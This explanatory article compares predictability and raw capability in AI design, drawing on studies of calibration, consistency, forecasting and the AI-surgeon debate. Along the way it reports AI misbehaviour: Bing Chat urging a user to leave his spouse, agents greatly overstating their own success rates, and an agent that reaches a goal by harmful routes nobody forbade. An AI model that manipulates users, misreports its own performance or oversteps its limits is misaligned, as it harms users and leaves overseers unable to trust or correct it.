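# Predictability and Raw Capability as Competing Goals in AI System Design

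## What it means for an AI system's competence to be predictable

An AI system's competence is predictable to the extent that people can tell beforehand which cases it will get right. Average performance is the share of cases it gets right over a whole test set. A system with a higher average may still be harder to rely on if its failures are harder to predict. Researchers disagree about how much weight designers should give to predictability. The disagreement matters most for general-purpose language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to almost any request, because no specification lists the tasks on which such a model has to work.

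*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving example to separate predictability from capability. Six AI systems each control a car, and each succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys, an invented figure kept the same for all six so that only the pattern of failure varies. A passenger can largely predict whether car A will arrive from how winding the road is, and whether car B will arrive from how foggy it is. For cars C and D, the passenger needs both facts. The failures of cars E and F show no simple relationship to bends or fog, and may have no pattern at all.

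If car A fails on winding roads, its owner can check the map before setting out and drive those stretches herself. The owner of car E has only the 62.5% figure, which is the same for every trip. Putting a human at the wheel as a safeguard helps her little, and Zhou, Casares and colleagues point out that it can make things worse if the driver cannot tell early enough when difficult conditions are coming. Someone who knew more than whether the road was foggy or winding might still be able to predict car E's failures, so the formal definition of unpredictability measures a system against the best predictor in some chosen set.

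The same problem arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or changing a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that both complete 60% of their tasks. One always succeeds on a fixed set of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 60% chance of success on any task. Suppose an office has 100 tasks. If it knows which 60 the first agent can do, it can assign those to the agent and the other 40 to its staff, and the agent will make no errors. If it gives any 60 tasks to the second agent, it should expect about 24 failures, and somebody has to check all 60 to find them.

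All of this assumes that the office can recognise the 60 tasks. If the agent always fails the same tasks but they have no visible feature in common, the office can predict failures only on tasks the agent has already tried.

### Behaviour and success

Predicting what a system will do is different from predicting whether the result will be good. Zhou, Casares and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. Suppose it sends every complaint to the same department, one that should receive 15% of them. Its output is completely predictable, but to predict which complaints it sends correctly, one has to work out which ones belong in that department, and that is the problem the program was meant to solve. Replacing a large neural network with simple rules therefore makes a system's behaviour easier to predict, but not necessarily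 its success.

Zhou, Casares and colleagues put the predictability of the one-department program at 0.70, assuming that 30% of the task is irreducibly uncertain. This figure deserves some caution, because a forecaster who always predicted failure would be right about 85% of the complaints but couldn't help anyone tell which ones had gone to the right department. The number of correct forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how useful the forecasts are. The paper's table also includes a program that is worthless even though its failures are perfectly predictable, because it always picks a wrong department.

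The debate about predictability and capability is mostly about predicting whether a system will succeed, rather than predicting each action it will take. Passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether they will arrive safely. They don't need a forecast of the car's every action, and nobody could give them one, because other drivers and pedestrians keep changing what it has to do. Safe arrival is easier to forecast, though still uncertain, since another car may swerve. When people ask an AI system for a wedding invitation or an illustration, they often do so precisely because they could not have foreseen what it would produce. Predictable behaviour does matter to those who must audit an agent or undo its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that a coding agent which edits files in a different order each time is harder to review, even when the finished code is correct.

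### Who makes the prediction

The prediction can come from the user, the system itself, or an external predictor, a separate model that estimates whether the system's result will be good. Each can make the prediction before or after the system runs. Judging the result afterwards is easier because the output is available to inspect, but it is too late if the system has already taken a harmful action.

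Users routinely predict how well an AI system will do. They hold back a request because they expect a poor answer, or they read an answer and reject it. They base these predictions on how hard a task looks, so their accuracy depends on difficulty concordance, the degree to which a system succeeds on what people find easy and fails only on what they find hard.

A system can estimate its own chance of success from the probabilities it computes for each word, or by stating its confidence when asked. Zhou, Casares and colleagues see several drawbacks in this. Word-level probabilities are available only after the system has run, which costs money, and the estimate draws only on the system's own training data, not on other systems' results on similar tasks. Training one model both to perform well and to report honestly on its performance can also make the two goals conflict.

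External predictors learn from records of past successes and failures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Casares and colleagues report results for 15 language models, using a predictor based on each task's demands, rated on scales for abilities such as quantitative reasoning and comprehension. Given one task that a model had solved and one that it had failed, the predictor gave the solved task a higher probability of success about 84% of the time. On kinds of task absent from its training data, the figure was 81%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from chance, but the predictor still ranked many failures above successes.

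### Calibration and consistency

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. If a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

Recent agents tend to be overconfident, some severely. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Google's Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, when the true rate was 22%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before acting, using only the task description. Every model was overconfident, by 13 to 38 points on one benchmark.

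A model's estimates of its own success can be informative even when they are too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the models they tested were overconfident, yet most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, an ability called discrimination. A manager can give such a model the half of the tasks it is most confident about and assign the rest to people, because this split depends only on how the model ranks the tasks.

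Calibration is of limited use when an agent's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding agent that reviews changes to software and flags possible bugs, with a confidence of about 70% in every flag. If 70% of the flags are right, the agent is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the team tell which flags are wrong. The Brier score reflects this weakness. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so a lower score is better. This agent scores 0.21, whereas an equally accurate agent that reported 95% on its correct flags and 30% on its wrong ones would score about 0.03.

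A consistent system gives the same result when someone runs the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two, with the same request and policy each time. They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over all tasks. Three successes in five give a score of 0.04. Five successes or none give 1, so an agent that wrongly denies the refund every time is perfectly consistent. The score also distinguishes between two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest gets 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task gets 0.04.

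### Scaling up, shaping up and the operating range

Much of the dispute concerns how developers improve language models. Scaling up means training a model with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more data and more computation. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI released in 2020 ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes regular mathematical relationships between parameters, data and computation and a model's training loss, a measure of its average error during training. Developers can therefore forecast roughly how good a larger model will be overall, but users can't tell from such a forecast which questions the model will get wrong.

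After this first training, a model only continues the text it receives. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) call the work of changing its behaviour afterwards "shaping up". This includes instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses), filters that screen the output, and human feedback. In a common form of human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score new answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

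These changes affect how a model fails as well as how often. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In an avoidant response, the model declines, hedges or produces text that doesn't answer the question, such as a list of further sums when it was asked to solve one. Abstention is deliberate avoidance, in which the system reports that it does not know or will not answer. Users can usually see that an avoidant response has left the question open, but a plausible wrong answer gives them no sign that it is wrong.

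Addition shows how a model can become more capable but harder to rely on. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so their performance was highly predictable and nobody used them as calculators. After some generations of scaling and shaping, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to trust them with arithmetic. But a model would then fail on "Add 3913 and 92", and perhaps get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

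In both periods, users lacked an operating range, the set of conditions in which a system's success is both high and predictable. Zhou, Casares and colleagues define it with two thresholds, a minimum success rate within the range and a maximum error in predicting success. The early models were predictable enough at addition, but their success rate was too low. The later models had a high success rate, but users couldn't tell where they would fail. If car A fails only on winding roads, its operating range is straighter roads, and it may suit someone who lives on a plain.

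### Three views of what to aim for

Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance, so a designer might choose a system with lower average performance if people can better foresee its failures. Those who would put capability first hold that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, since a model that never failed would be perfectly predictable. Rabanser and colleagues present this argument in order to dispute it. A third position is to use the strongest available system only within its operating range and leave the remaining cases to people or other tools.

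## The case for making predictability a design goal

Zhou, Casares and colleagues hold that predictability "should be prioritised over performance" because trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all require somebody to anticipate how well a system will do. In their example, a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel. Engineers may be able to explain the failure afterwards, but the more important question is whether anyone could have predicted it before the robot set out.

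Software engineers already forecast the average time between bugs, and machine-learning researchers predict a model's average error on new data. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that such averages are no longer enough for general-purpose systems. Nobody can verify that a language model will work on every request, but it can still be useful if people know which requests it will handle well. To know that, they need forecasts for individual requests.

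### What depends on prediction

Predictability is most directly linked to safety. A company that wants to run a system only where it is safe needs a rule for when to stop it, such as a limit on the probability of harm. To apply that limit, the company has to estimate the probability in each case. Human control also depends on prediction. A supervisor can stop a system or reject its decisions, but one who can't tell when it is likely to fail must either check everything or miss some failures. Zhou, Casares and colleagues cite earlier warnings that human supervision can give a "false sense of security".

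Users can trust a system too much or too little. If they can predict its errors, they can accept its good answers and check the doubtful ones. For a system to be aligned, in the sense of serving people's interests and values, requests should turn out well for the people who make them. Whether they do may differ between users, so a predictor needs information about the user and the context as well as the request.

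The argument from liability rests on foreseeability. Zhou, Casares and colleagues say liability applies when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. They would ask whether any diligent method that was available and conceivable could have predicted the harm, which is a stricter test than whether the designers did predict it.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a dispute in which a customer had no way to predict whether a chatbot's answer would be correct. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused him a refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The airline argued that he should have checked the information elsewhere. But nothing in the answer marked it as doubtful, so he would have had to check every answer, and the chatbot would have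 saved him no work. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

These arguments establish that some predictability is necessary, but not that it should always come before performance. If a hospital can't tell when a diagnostic system will be wrong, a few extra points of accuracy may not make the system safe to use. Once the hospital can predict the system's errors well enough, improving accuracy may help patients more than improving those predictions further. Zhou, Casares and colleagues also make the weaker claim that more predictable systems are preferable when all else is equal, which hardly anyone would dispute. The disagreement is about how much performance to give up for predictability, and discussing that requires a measure of both.

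### Expected validity and unpredictability

Zhou, Casares and colleagues call the first quantity expected validity, or *V*. Validity is a score for how good an outcome is. It can record whether an answer was correct, whether a car arrived safely, or how many hours of work a coding assistant saved. Expected validity is the average of this score over the situations the system encounters. If the score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *V* is average performance, which is 62.5% for each of the six cars in the driving example.

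The second quantity is unpredictability, or *Q*. Its definition starts from a set of possible predictors, *F*. Each predictor looks at the case, the system and the user, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. A scoring rule then compares the forecast with what happened, and gives a higher score to a worse forecast. *Q* is the lowest average score that any predictor in the set can reach:

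*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*(*i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)], where the minimum is over all predictors *p̂* in *F*.

Here *i* is the case, *s* the system, *u* the user, *v* the outcome, *S* the scoring rule and E the average over cases. The scoring rule has to be "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is proper.

Under the full definition, the outcome can also depend on everything that happened earlier and on how far ahead the prediction looks. Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft released as a preview in 2023, shows why the history can matter. Rabanser and colleagues describe how it became erratic in long conversations and, in one of them, tried to convince a user to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A predictor given only the user's latest message would have lacked an important warning sign, the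 length of the conversation.

### Why unpredictability depends on the predictor

*Q* describes a system together with a set of predictors. Failures can look random until someone finds the pattern behind them, which takes data, computing power and time, so Zhou, Casares and colleagues limit the set of predictors by a budget for such resources. If the set contained every function a computer can calculate, any deterministic system would have a *Q* of 0, because one of those functions would forecast every case correctly. Users would not benefit, because they have no practical way of finding that function.

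The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, provides data on how much the predictor matters. Developers entered agents that had to find rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena, in tasks adapted mostly from research on animal cognition. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) analysed how 68 agents did on 99 of the simplest tasks, using three-quarters of the results to build forecasts of success and the rest to test them.

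A forecaster who knew only the average success rate across all agents had a Brier score of 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Knowing each agent's success rate brought the score down to 0.176. Adding features of the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance from the agent, brought it down to 0.148. Most of the improvement (0.072 out of 0.100) came from knowing which agent was running. Some agents solved nearly all the tasks and others very few, so one could forecast their results fairly well without looking at the task.

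*Q* depends on the predictor, so a claim that a system is predictable is incomplete unless it specifies who can predict it. A laboratory with records of thousands of test drives may be able to foresee most of a car's failures, while a passenger with a map and a weather forecast can foresee only a few. The proposed liability test would hold a company to the laboratory's standard, but passengers decide whether to get into the car based on what they themselves know.

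### Uncertainty that no predictor can remove

Some unpredictability remains however good the predictor is. Suppose that a system succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task, like a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives the probability of success as *q* has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². A forecast of 100% gives 0.30, and a forecast of 50% gives 0.25. The best forecast is the true probability, 70%, with a score of

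0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

More data or computing power can't lower this figure. Statisticians call such uncertainty aleatoric, and they call uncertainty that more knowledge could remove epistemic.

For a coin with success probability *p*, the best possible score is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who knows only a system's average performance gets the same score. Consider again the two agents that both complete 60% of their tasks, one always failing the same tasks and the other failing at random. A forecaster who knows only the average scores 0.24 on both. Someone who can recognise the tasks the first agent fails can lower the score for that agent to 0, but no one can do better than 0.24 on the second.

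The formula also makes it harder to compare systems with different averages. Zhou, Casares and colleagues report results for four versions of GPT-3 on a data-formatting task. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 52% to 69%, and the Brier score of an external predictor fell from 0.144 to 0.125, so the largest model was the most accurate and the easiest to predict. But the score of a forecaster who knew only each model's average accuracy would also have fallen, from about 0.25 to about 0.21, because 69% is further from 50%. The external predictor's score was about 58% of this baseline for both models. The largest model's lower *Q* thus seems to reflect its higher accuracy, with no sign that its failures followed a clearer pattern.

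### The frontier between validity and predictability

A designer who only minimised *Q* could end up with a useless system. If a system always fails, a predictor that always forecasts failure is always right, and *Q* is 0. (A system that always succeeds also has a *Q* of 0, and the argument for putting capability first starts from this fact.) Zhou, Casares and colleagues therefore look for systems on a Pareto frontier of predictability and average performance. A system is on the frontier if no available alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Designers can discard everything off the frontier. To choose among the remaining systems, they have to decide how much average performance they would give up for a given gain in predictability, and they will decide differently for a self-driving car than for a chatbot that helps with homework.

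To illustrate this choice, Zhou, Casares and colleagues compare two agents from the Animal-AI Olympics. They write that Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, so a designer might prefer Juohmaru. The published results don't support the claim about accuracy. Burnell and colleagues, whose analysis they cite, describe the two agents as having "similar success rates". *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which used 69 task instances from the competition, gives Sparklemotion an accuracy of 36% and Juohmaru 54%. On those figures, Juohmaru was both more accurate and more predictable, so a designer would not have faced a trade-off.

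There is stronger evidence that the two agents failed in different ways. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and most of its failures were on small or distant rewards. Sparklemotion's failures were scattered across rewards of all sizes and distances. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru might therefore be the better agent to deploy.

Yet they also found that Sparklemotion did much better when the reward was on one side of it than on the other. They had classed the side as an irrelevant feature because it shouldn't make a task harder. A predictor that took the side into account could have foreseen some failures that looked random. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* allowed for a left–right bias and estimated the random noise in each agent's results on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates were 0.31 for Sparklemotion and 0.26 for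 Juohmaru, with uncertainties of 0.13 and 0.17, so the difference may be due to chance.

The agent y.yang is a somewhat better example. It solved 70% of the 69 instances, well above Juohmaru's 54%, and its failures formed an odd diagonal pattern across sizes and distances. But its noise estimate, 0.22, was no higher than Juohmaru's. The competition helps explain how a designer could weigh *V* against *Q*, but it is weak evidence that more accurate agents are less predictable.

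### Simple systems with unpredictable errors

Zhou, Casares and colleagues use the one-department complaints program to warn that designers can't rely on simplicity to lower *Q*. When a system has learned little about its task, whoever has to predict its errors must learn the task instead.

When a task has only two possible answers, there is a limit to how far predictability and performance can diverge. If a spam filter marked every message as legitimate and someone had an easy way to tell when it was wrong, they could reverse those decisions and get a more accurate filter. Open-ended tasks are different, because knowing that a proof or a program will be wrong doesn't provide a correct one. A user may foresee most of a system's failures on such tasks but be unable to fix any of them, so a designer may have to choose between a system with foreseeable failures and one with fewer failures. Zhou,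 Casares and colleagues suggest changing how systems are trained, for example by penalizing errors on easy tasks more heavily.

### The argument from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar view from a survey of industries in which failures can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power, railways and car manufacturing. Engineers in every field surveyed look beyond a system's average success rate. They also ask whether it behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether they know how it will fail and how much harm a failure would do. In *New Paper*, an essay about this research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature.

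Aviation and nuclear power treat variation as a problem in itself. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires flight-critical programs to be deterministic, meaning that they always produce the same output for the same input. The nuclear standard IEEE 603 requires safety systems to act reproducibly and within tight time limits. A reactor shutdown system that was fast on average but sometimes far too slow would be unacceptable.

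Engineers also try to identify as many failure modes as they can. In nuclear power, they model thousands of ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Aircraft certification divides failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and the permitted probability falls as the severity rises. For catastrophic failures, the target is less than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers cannot estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of, or plan a response to it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that failures people expect are better than rare ones that nobody can predict, although in their appendix they say only that this is "often" the case.

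The more cautious wording is easier to defend. A frequent, severe failure that everyone expects can still be worse than a rare surprise, especially when people have no alternative to using the system. Aviation also does not show that designers should accept a weaker system for the sake of predictability, because regulators demand both predictable behaviour and extremely rare failures. Aircraft engineers can meet both demands partly because they know what each component must do and under what conditions.

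Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score is also narrower than *Q*, because it depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent whose stated confidence is unreliable may still be predictable to someone with a record of its past failures, so a poor score doesn't prove that *Q* is high.

### Whether the analogy holds for general-purpose models

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand will occur and what the operating conditions are. Rabanser and colleagues accept that none of this is well defined for AI agents. People may disagree about whether an agent has failed if it reaches the correct result in an unsafe way. The agent may encounter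 websites, tools and instructions that its designers did not anticipate. Its operating conditions also shift as software, data and users' habits change.

Without an agreed mix of tasks, a measured failure rate can be almost arbitrary. Burnell and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches the reward in half of 100 trials. If it then succeeds in 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of it, its success rate rises to about 95%, although it is no better at navigating. An aircraft manufacturer can check its assumptions against records of real flights. The developer of a general-purpose model can look at past requests, but users keep finding new uses for the model. The work of Zhou, Casares and colleagues has the same problem, because *V* and *Q* are also averages over a set of situations.

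This is a serious objection to adopting aviation's numerical guarantees, because nobody can credibly promise a failure rate of one in a billion for a system whose tasks nobody has listed. It is a weaker objection to the underlying principle. Whether or not a system has a specification, people who can't tell when it will fail can't prepare for the failure. Forecasts for individual cases may even matter more when nobody can state a meaningful overall failure rate. These forecasts can also work to some extent on new kinds of task. The external predictor based on task demands was only about three percentage points worse at ranking successes above failures on kinds of task absent from its training data.

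Rabanser and colleagues reply that software reliability engineers also began by measuring, counting defects and estimating failure rates before they had mature formal models. Rabanser and colleagues present their own measures as a first step and want the field to eventually define failures and operating conditions for agents.

The analogy fits better once a company gives a general-purpose model a particular job. An airline can require its customer service agent to verify each caller's identity, get confirmation before changing a booking, and pass refunds above $500 to a supervisor. If the agent skips the identity check, it has failed, even if the caller turns out to be the account holder. But success is hard to specify even for such a narrow job. Rabanser and colleagues used a benchmark that simulates customer service, and dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found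 errors in them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

Some uses also benefit from variation. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. During training, a model may need to try different approaches to discover better ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let practitioners leave out measures that conflict with their purpose. This exception covers only variation in what a system produces, and people who use a brainstorming tool still benefit from knowing whether it is likely to give them good ideas.

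## The case for putting capability first

Four arguments for putting capability first come from debates about the mathematics of forecasting, medical ethics, the theory of intelligence and the everyday use of language models. Their proponents can accept that predictable errors are useful, but they hold that designers will usually help users more by making a system more capable than by making its failures easier to predict.

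### A system that never fails

The first argument follows from the formalism of Zhou, Casares and colleagues. A system that always succeeds has an unpredictability, *Q*, of 0, and forecasting its results takes no data or skill, because a constant forecast of success is always right. Someone who puts capability first can therefore argue that greater accuracy eventually removes the uncertainty as well.

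Anyone can also make this kind of prediction. If a car arrived safely on 999 of 1,000 journeys, a passenger could forecast the outcome of the next one almost as well as a laboratory with detailed test records.

But *Q* is also 0 for a system that always fails, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so predictability can get worse as a system moves from always failing to always succeeding. For a forecaster who knows only the success rate *p*, the best Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.09 at 10% success, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. When a model improves from 10% to 50% on some kind of task, it becomes more useful but much harder for this forecaster to predict, whereas users of the 10% model knew not to rely on it. A further improvement to 90% makes the model as predictable as it was at 10%. But a general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, and it may only be reaching 50% on some while it approaches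 90% on others.

A gain in accuracy can make a system less predictable even above 50%, where the argument looks stronger because *p*(1 − *p*) falls with every gain. That product is only an upper limit on *Q*, and a system whose failures follow a visible pattern can be far below it. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and fails only on those that involve a table. Anyone who knows this can forecast every result, so *Q* is 0. Its successor answers 90% correctly and fails at random, so *Q* is 0.09. Users of the old model could answer the 20 table questions in every 100 themselves and have no errors, while users of the new one would have to check all 100 answers to find about 10 errors.

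A good forecasting score doesn't help anyone find the remaining errors, even when accuracy is very high. At 99% accuracy, a person has to check about 100 answers to find one error, compared with about 10 at 90%. Patterns in the failures also take longer to discover, because collecting 50 failures takes about 500 answers at 90% accuracy and 5,000 at 99%.

The results for the four GPT-3 models on data formatting give the limit argument modest support. Zhou and colleagues report how well each model's own confidence predicted its success, and the Brier score fell from 0.122 for the smallest model to 0.096 for the largest. As a share of *p*(1 − *p*), it fell from about 49% to 45%, so the largest model's confidence was slightly more informative even after allowing for its higher accuracy. The external predictor showed no such gain, and the results cover only models from 2020 on one kind of task.

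### The opaque surgeon

On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to suppose that they had cancer. They could choose an AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90% of patients, or a human surgeon who cured 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. The question implies that a patient cares most about being cured, and that a ban on opaque surgeons would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured. Hinton has also argued that people can't always explain themselves. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he gives the example of recognising a written number, which people can do without being able to say how.

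Many specialists share the intuition that performance can matter more than explainability. At a machine-learning conference in Montreal in December 2018, an audience of researchers and executives was asked to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of causing death and a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance of failure. All but one of those who voted chose the robot.

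The philosopher Alex John London developed the argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, doctors should rely on careful tests of what works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no good reason to expect benefits that offset the loss of accuracy.

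Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that the lethal prejudice could instead be a preference for black boxes, because a less accurate model that doctors can interpret may do more for patients' health than a more accurate black box. A diagnostic model's effect on health depends on what doctors do with its output, and they may misapply or ignore a result they don't understand. Hinton avoids this complication in his example by stating the cure rates directly.

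Hinton and London both argue about explanation, and their arguments apply only partly to predicting errors. Engineers may be able to explain a failure that nobody could have predicted, and a hospital may be able to predict an opaque system's failures from its records of which patients recovered. Patients may therefore be able to do without explanations and still need to know when the system is likely to fail. London's point about the harm of accepting lower accuracy does apply. If a hospital chooses a weaker system because its errors are easier to predict, some patients will go without a correct diagnosis that the stronger system would have given them, and the hospital has to show that predicting errors brings a benefit that outweighs this harm.

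London's own proposals include a role for predicting how a system will perform. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and developers to look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. Meeting both requirements would come close to specifying an operating range for each system.

London applies this reasoning to a well-known neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was more accurate than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate, transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that it would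 be a mistake to use its scores to decide who needed intensive care. In either case, a hospital has to know beforehand which decisions the scores would distort.

### Which patients each surgeon fails

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton by asking about the 10% of patients the AI surgeon fails. If its training data contained too many white men, it might consistently do worse for Black people and women. The essay *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* takes this further by asking how much the AI's failures overlap with the human surgeon's. If both fail on the most severe cases, and the AI fails on only half as many, every patient should prefer the AI. But the AI might fail on the 10% of tumours that are least typical, while the human fails on small tumours.

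Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such patients, and small tumours are equally common among the typical and atypical cases. The AI alone would cure 900 patients and the human alone 800. If the hospital can recognise the 100 atypical tumours beforehand, it can send those patients to the human, who will cure 80 of them, for a total of 980. It could also reach 980 without knowing anything about the AI's failures, by sending the 200 patients with small tumours to the AI, which would cure 180, and the other 800 to the human, who would cure them all. Knowing beforehand where either surgeon will fail therefore lets the hospital cure 80 more patients than the AI would alone, but only if both surgeons are available. A hospital that had to use one surgeon for everyone should choose the AI.

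Baeza-Yates (2021), in the Spanish essay *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, also argues that a rational patient would not decide from an average alone. Patients would want to know how errors vary with the complexity of the cancer and with how much they differ from the people in the training data. He wants AI surgeons to come with warnings about when not to use them, just as drugs carry warnings for pregnant women or people with allergies. He concedes that hardly any studies measure errors by case complexity, and his imagined patient ends up choosing the human surgeon on instinct.

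That patient's choice is hard to defend on outcomes alone. When nobody can predict which patients an AI surgeon will fail, the overall cure rate is the best evidence available, and *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* accepts that the patient should then choose the AI. Hinton's argument is therefore sound as a default, but it does not show that the hospital should stop looking for the pattern in the failures.

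### Kasparov's moves and Kasparov's victory

Another argument for capability is that people may be able to predict what a system cleverer than themselves will achieve, even if they can't predict each step it will take. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, so his guess at the next move would be the same for either player: the best one he could find. Yet he can predict that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city may not know which way their friend will turn at the next junction, but can be confident that the friend will get them there.

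On this view, skill makes the outcome easier to predict even though it makes the steps harder to predict. The stronger Kasparov is compared with his chess opponent, the more confident an observer can be that he will win. Anyone who could predict each of Kasparov's moves could play them and would be as strong as he is, but a weaker observer can still predict who will win. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result, and the chess example suggests why one might expect this. The paper's epigraph is Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence differs from the noise of a random number generator. A player who chose moves at random would also be hard to predict move by move, but would lose to any grandmaster.

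This is a good answer to anyone who demands a forecast of every step, which Zhou and colleagues do not. The disagreement with them is over whether greater capability makes success itself easier to predict.

Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and trusts his ability, based on his record in games played under the same rules. That record wouldn't show whether Kasparov could do something unrelated, such as find his way to an airport. A general-purpose language model takes on many unrelated tasks, and success at a hard task may not even guarantee success at an easier one of the same kind. For example, models that could add 50-digit numbers still failed at 3913 + 92.

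One reader replied under Yudkowsky's post that there is nothing mysterious about predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat is not intelligent, but it measures the temperature and corrects it. The example suggests that designers can sometimes make a system's success predictable by giving it a clear goal and reliable feedback, without making it more intelligent. Capability still sets a limit, because a thermostat cannot keep a room at 20°C on a freezing night if the heater is too weak.

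The chess argument also leaves out harm done on the way to the goal. Kasparov can't win by breaking the rules, but a friend driving someone to the airport might get there by running red lights. The passenger's forecast of arrival would be correct even though the drive was dangerous. An AI agent that can edit files or spend money has similar freedom, so its supervisors need to forecast whether it will stay within acceptable limits as well as whether it will finish the task. A more capable agent may find more ways to finish, including some that its supervisors never thought to forbid.

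### Surprise and the cost of declining

Another reason to put capability first is that surprising output can be valuable. Zhou and colleagues, citing Ganguli and colleagues (2022), accept that the promise of original, unpredictable output is one reason to use AI. But they argue that a company can welcome a surprising marketing speech and still want to forecast its quality, including whether it will persuade people to buy the product.

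Quality is harder to forecast for very original work. A predictor trained on past speeches has little relevant data when a new one resembles none of them, and it may therefore give the speech a low chance of success. A company that used only speeches with good forecasts could discard its best one. In such cases, preferring predictable quality does reduce originality, and those who put capability first have a fair point.

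Declining to answer withholds some answers that would have been right, and this loss is easier to measure. Zhou and colleagues describe a test in which an external predictor screened data-formatting tasks before GPT-3 models attempted them, rejecting any task with an estimated chance of success below 1%. Screening avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Without screening, the models would have got 552 of every 1,000 tasks right and 448 wrong. With it, they got about 544 right and 242 wrong, and accuracy on the tasks they attempted rose from 55% to 69%. Screening also saved users the cost of running the models on the rejected tasks.

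Few users would object to that exchange, but it left 242 wrong answers. To remove more of them, the predictor would have to reject tasks with a better chance of success, so users would lose more correct answers for each wrong one avoided. If the predictor is well calibrated, rejecting tasks with a 40% chance of success loses four correct answers for every six failures avoided. Whether users should accept this depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily they can spot it.

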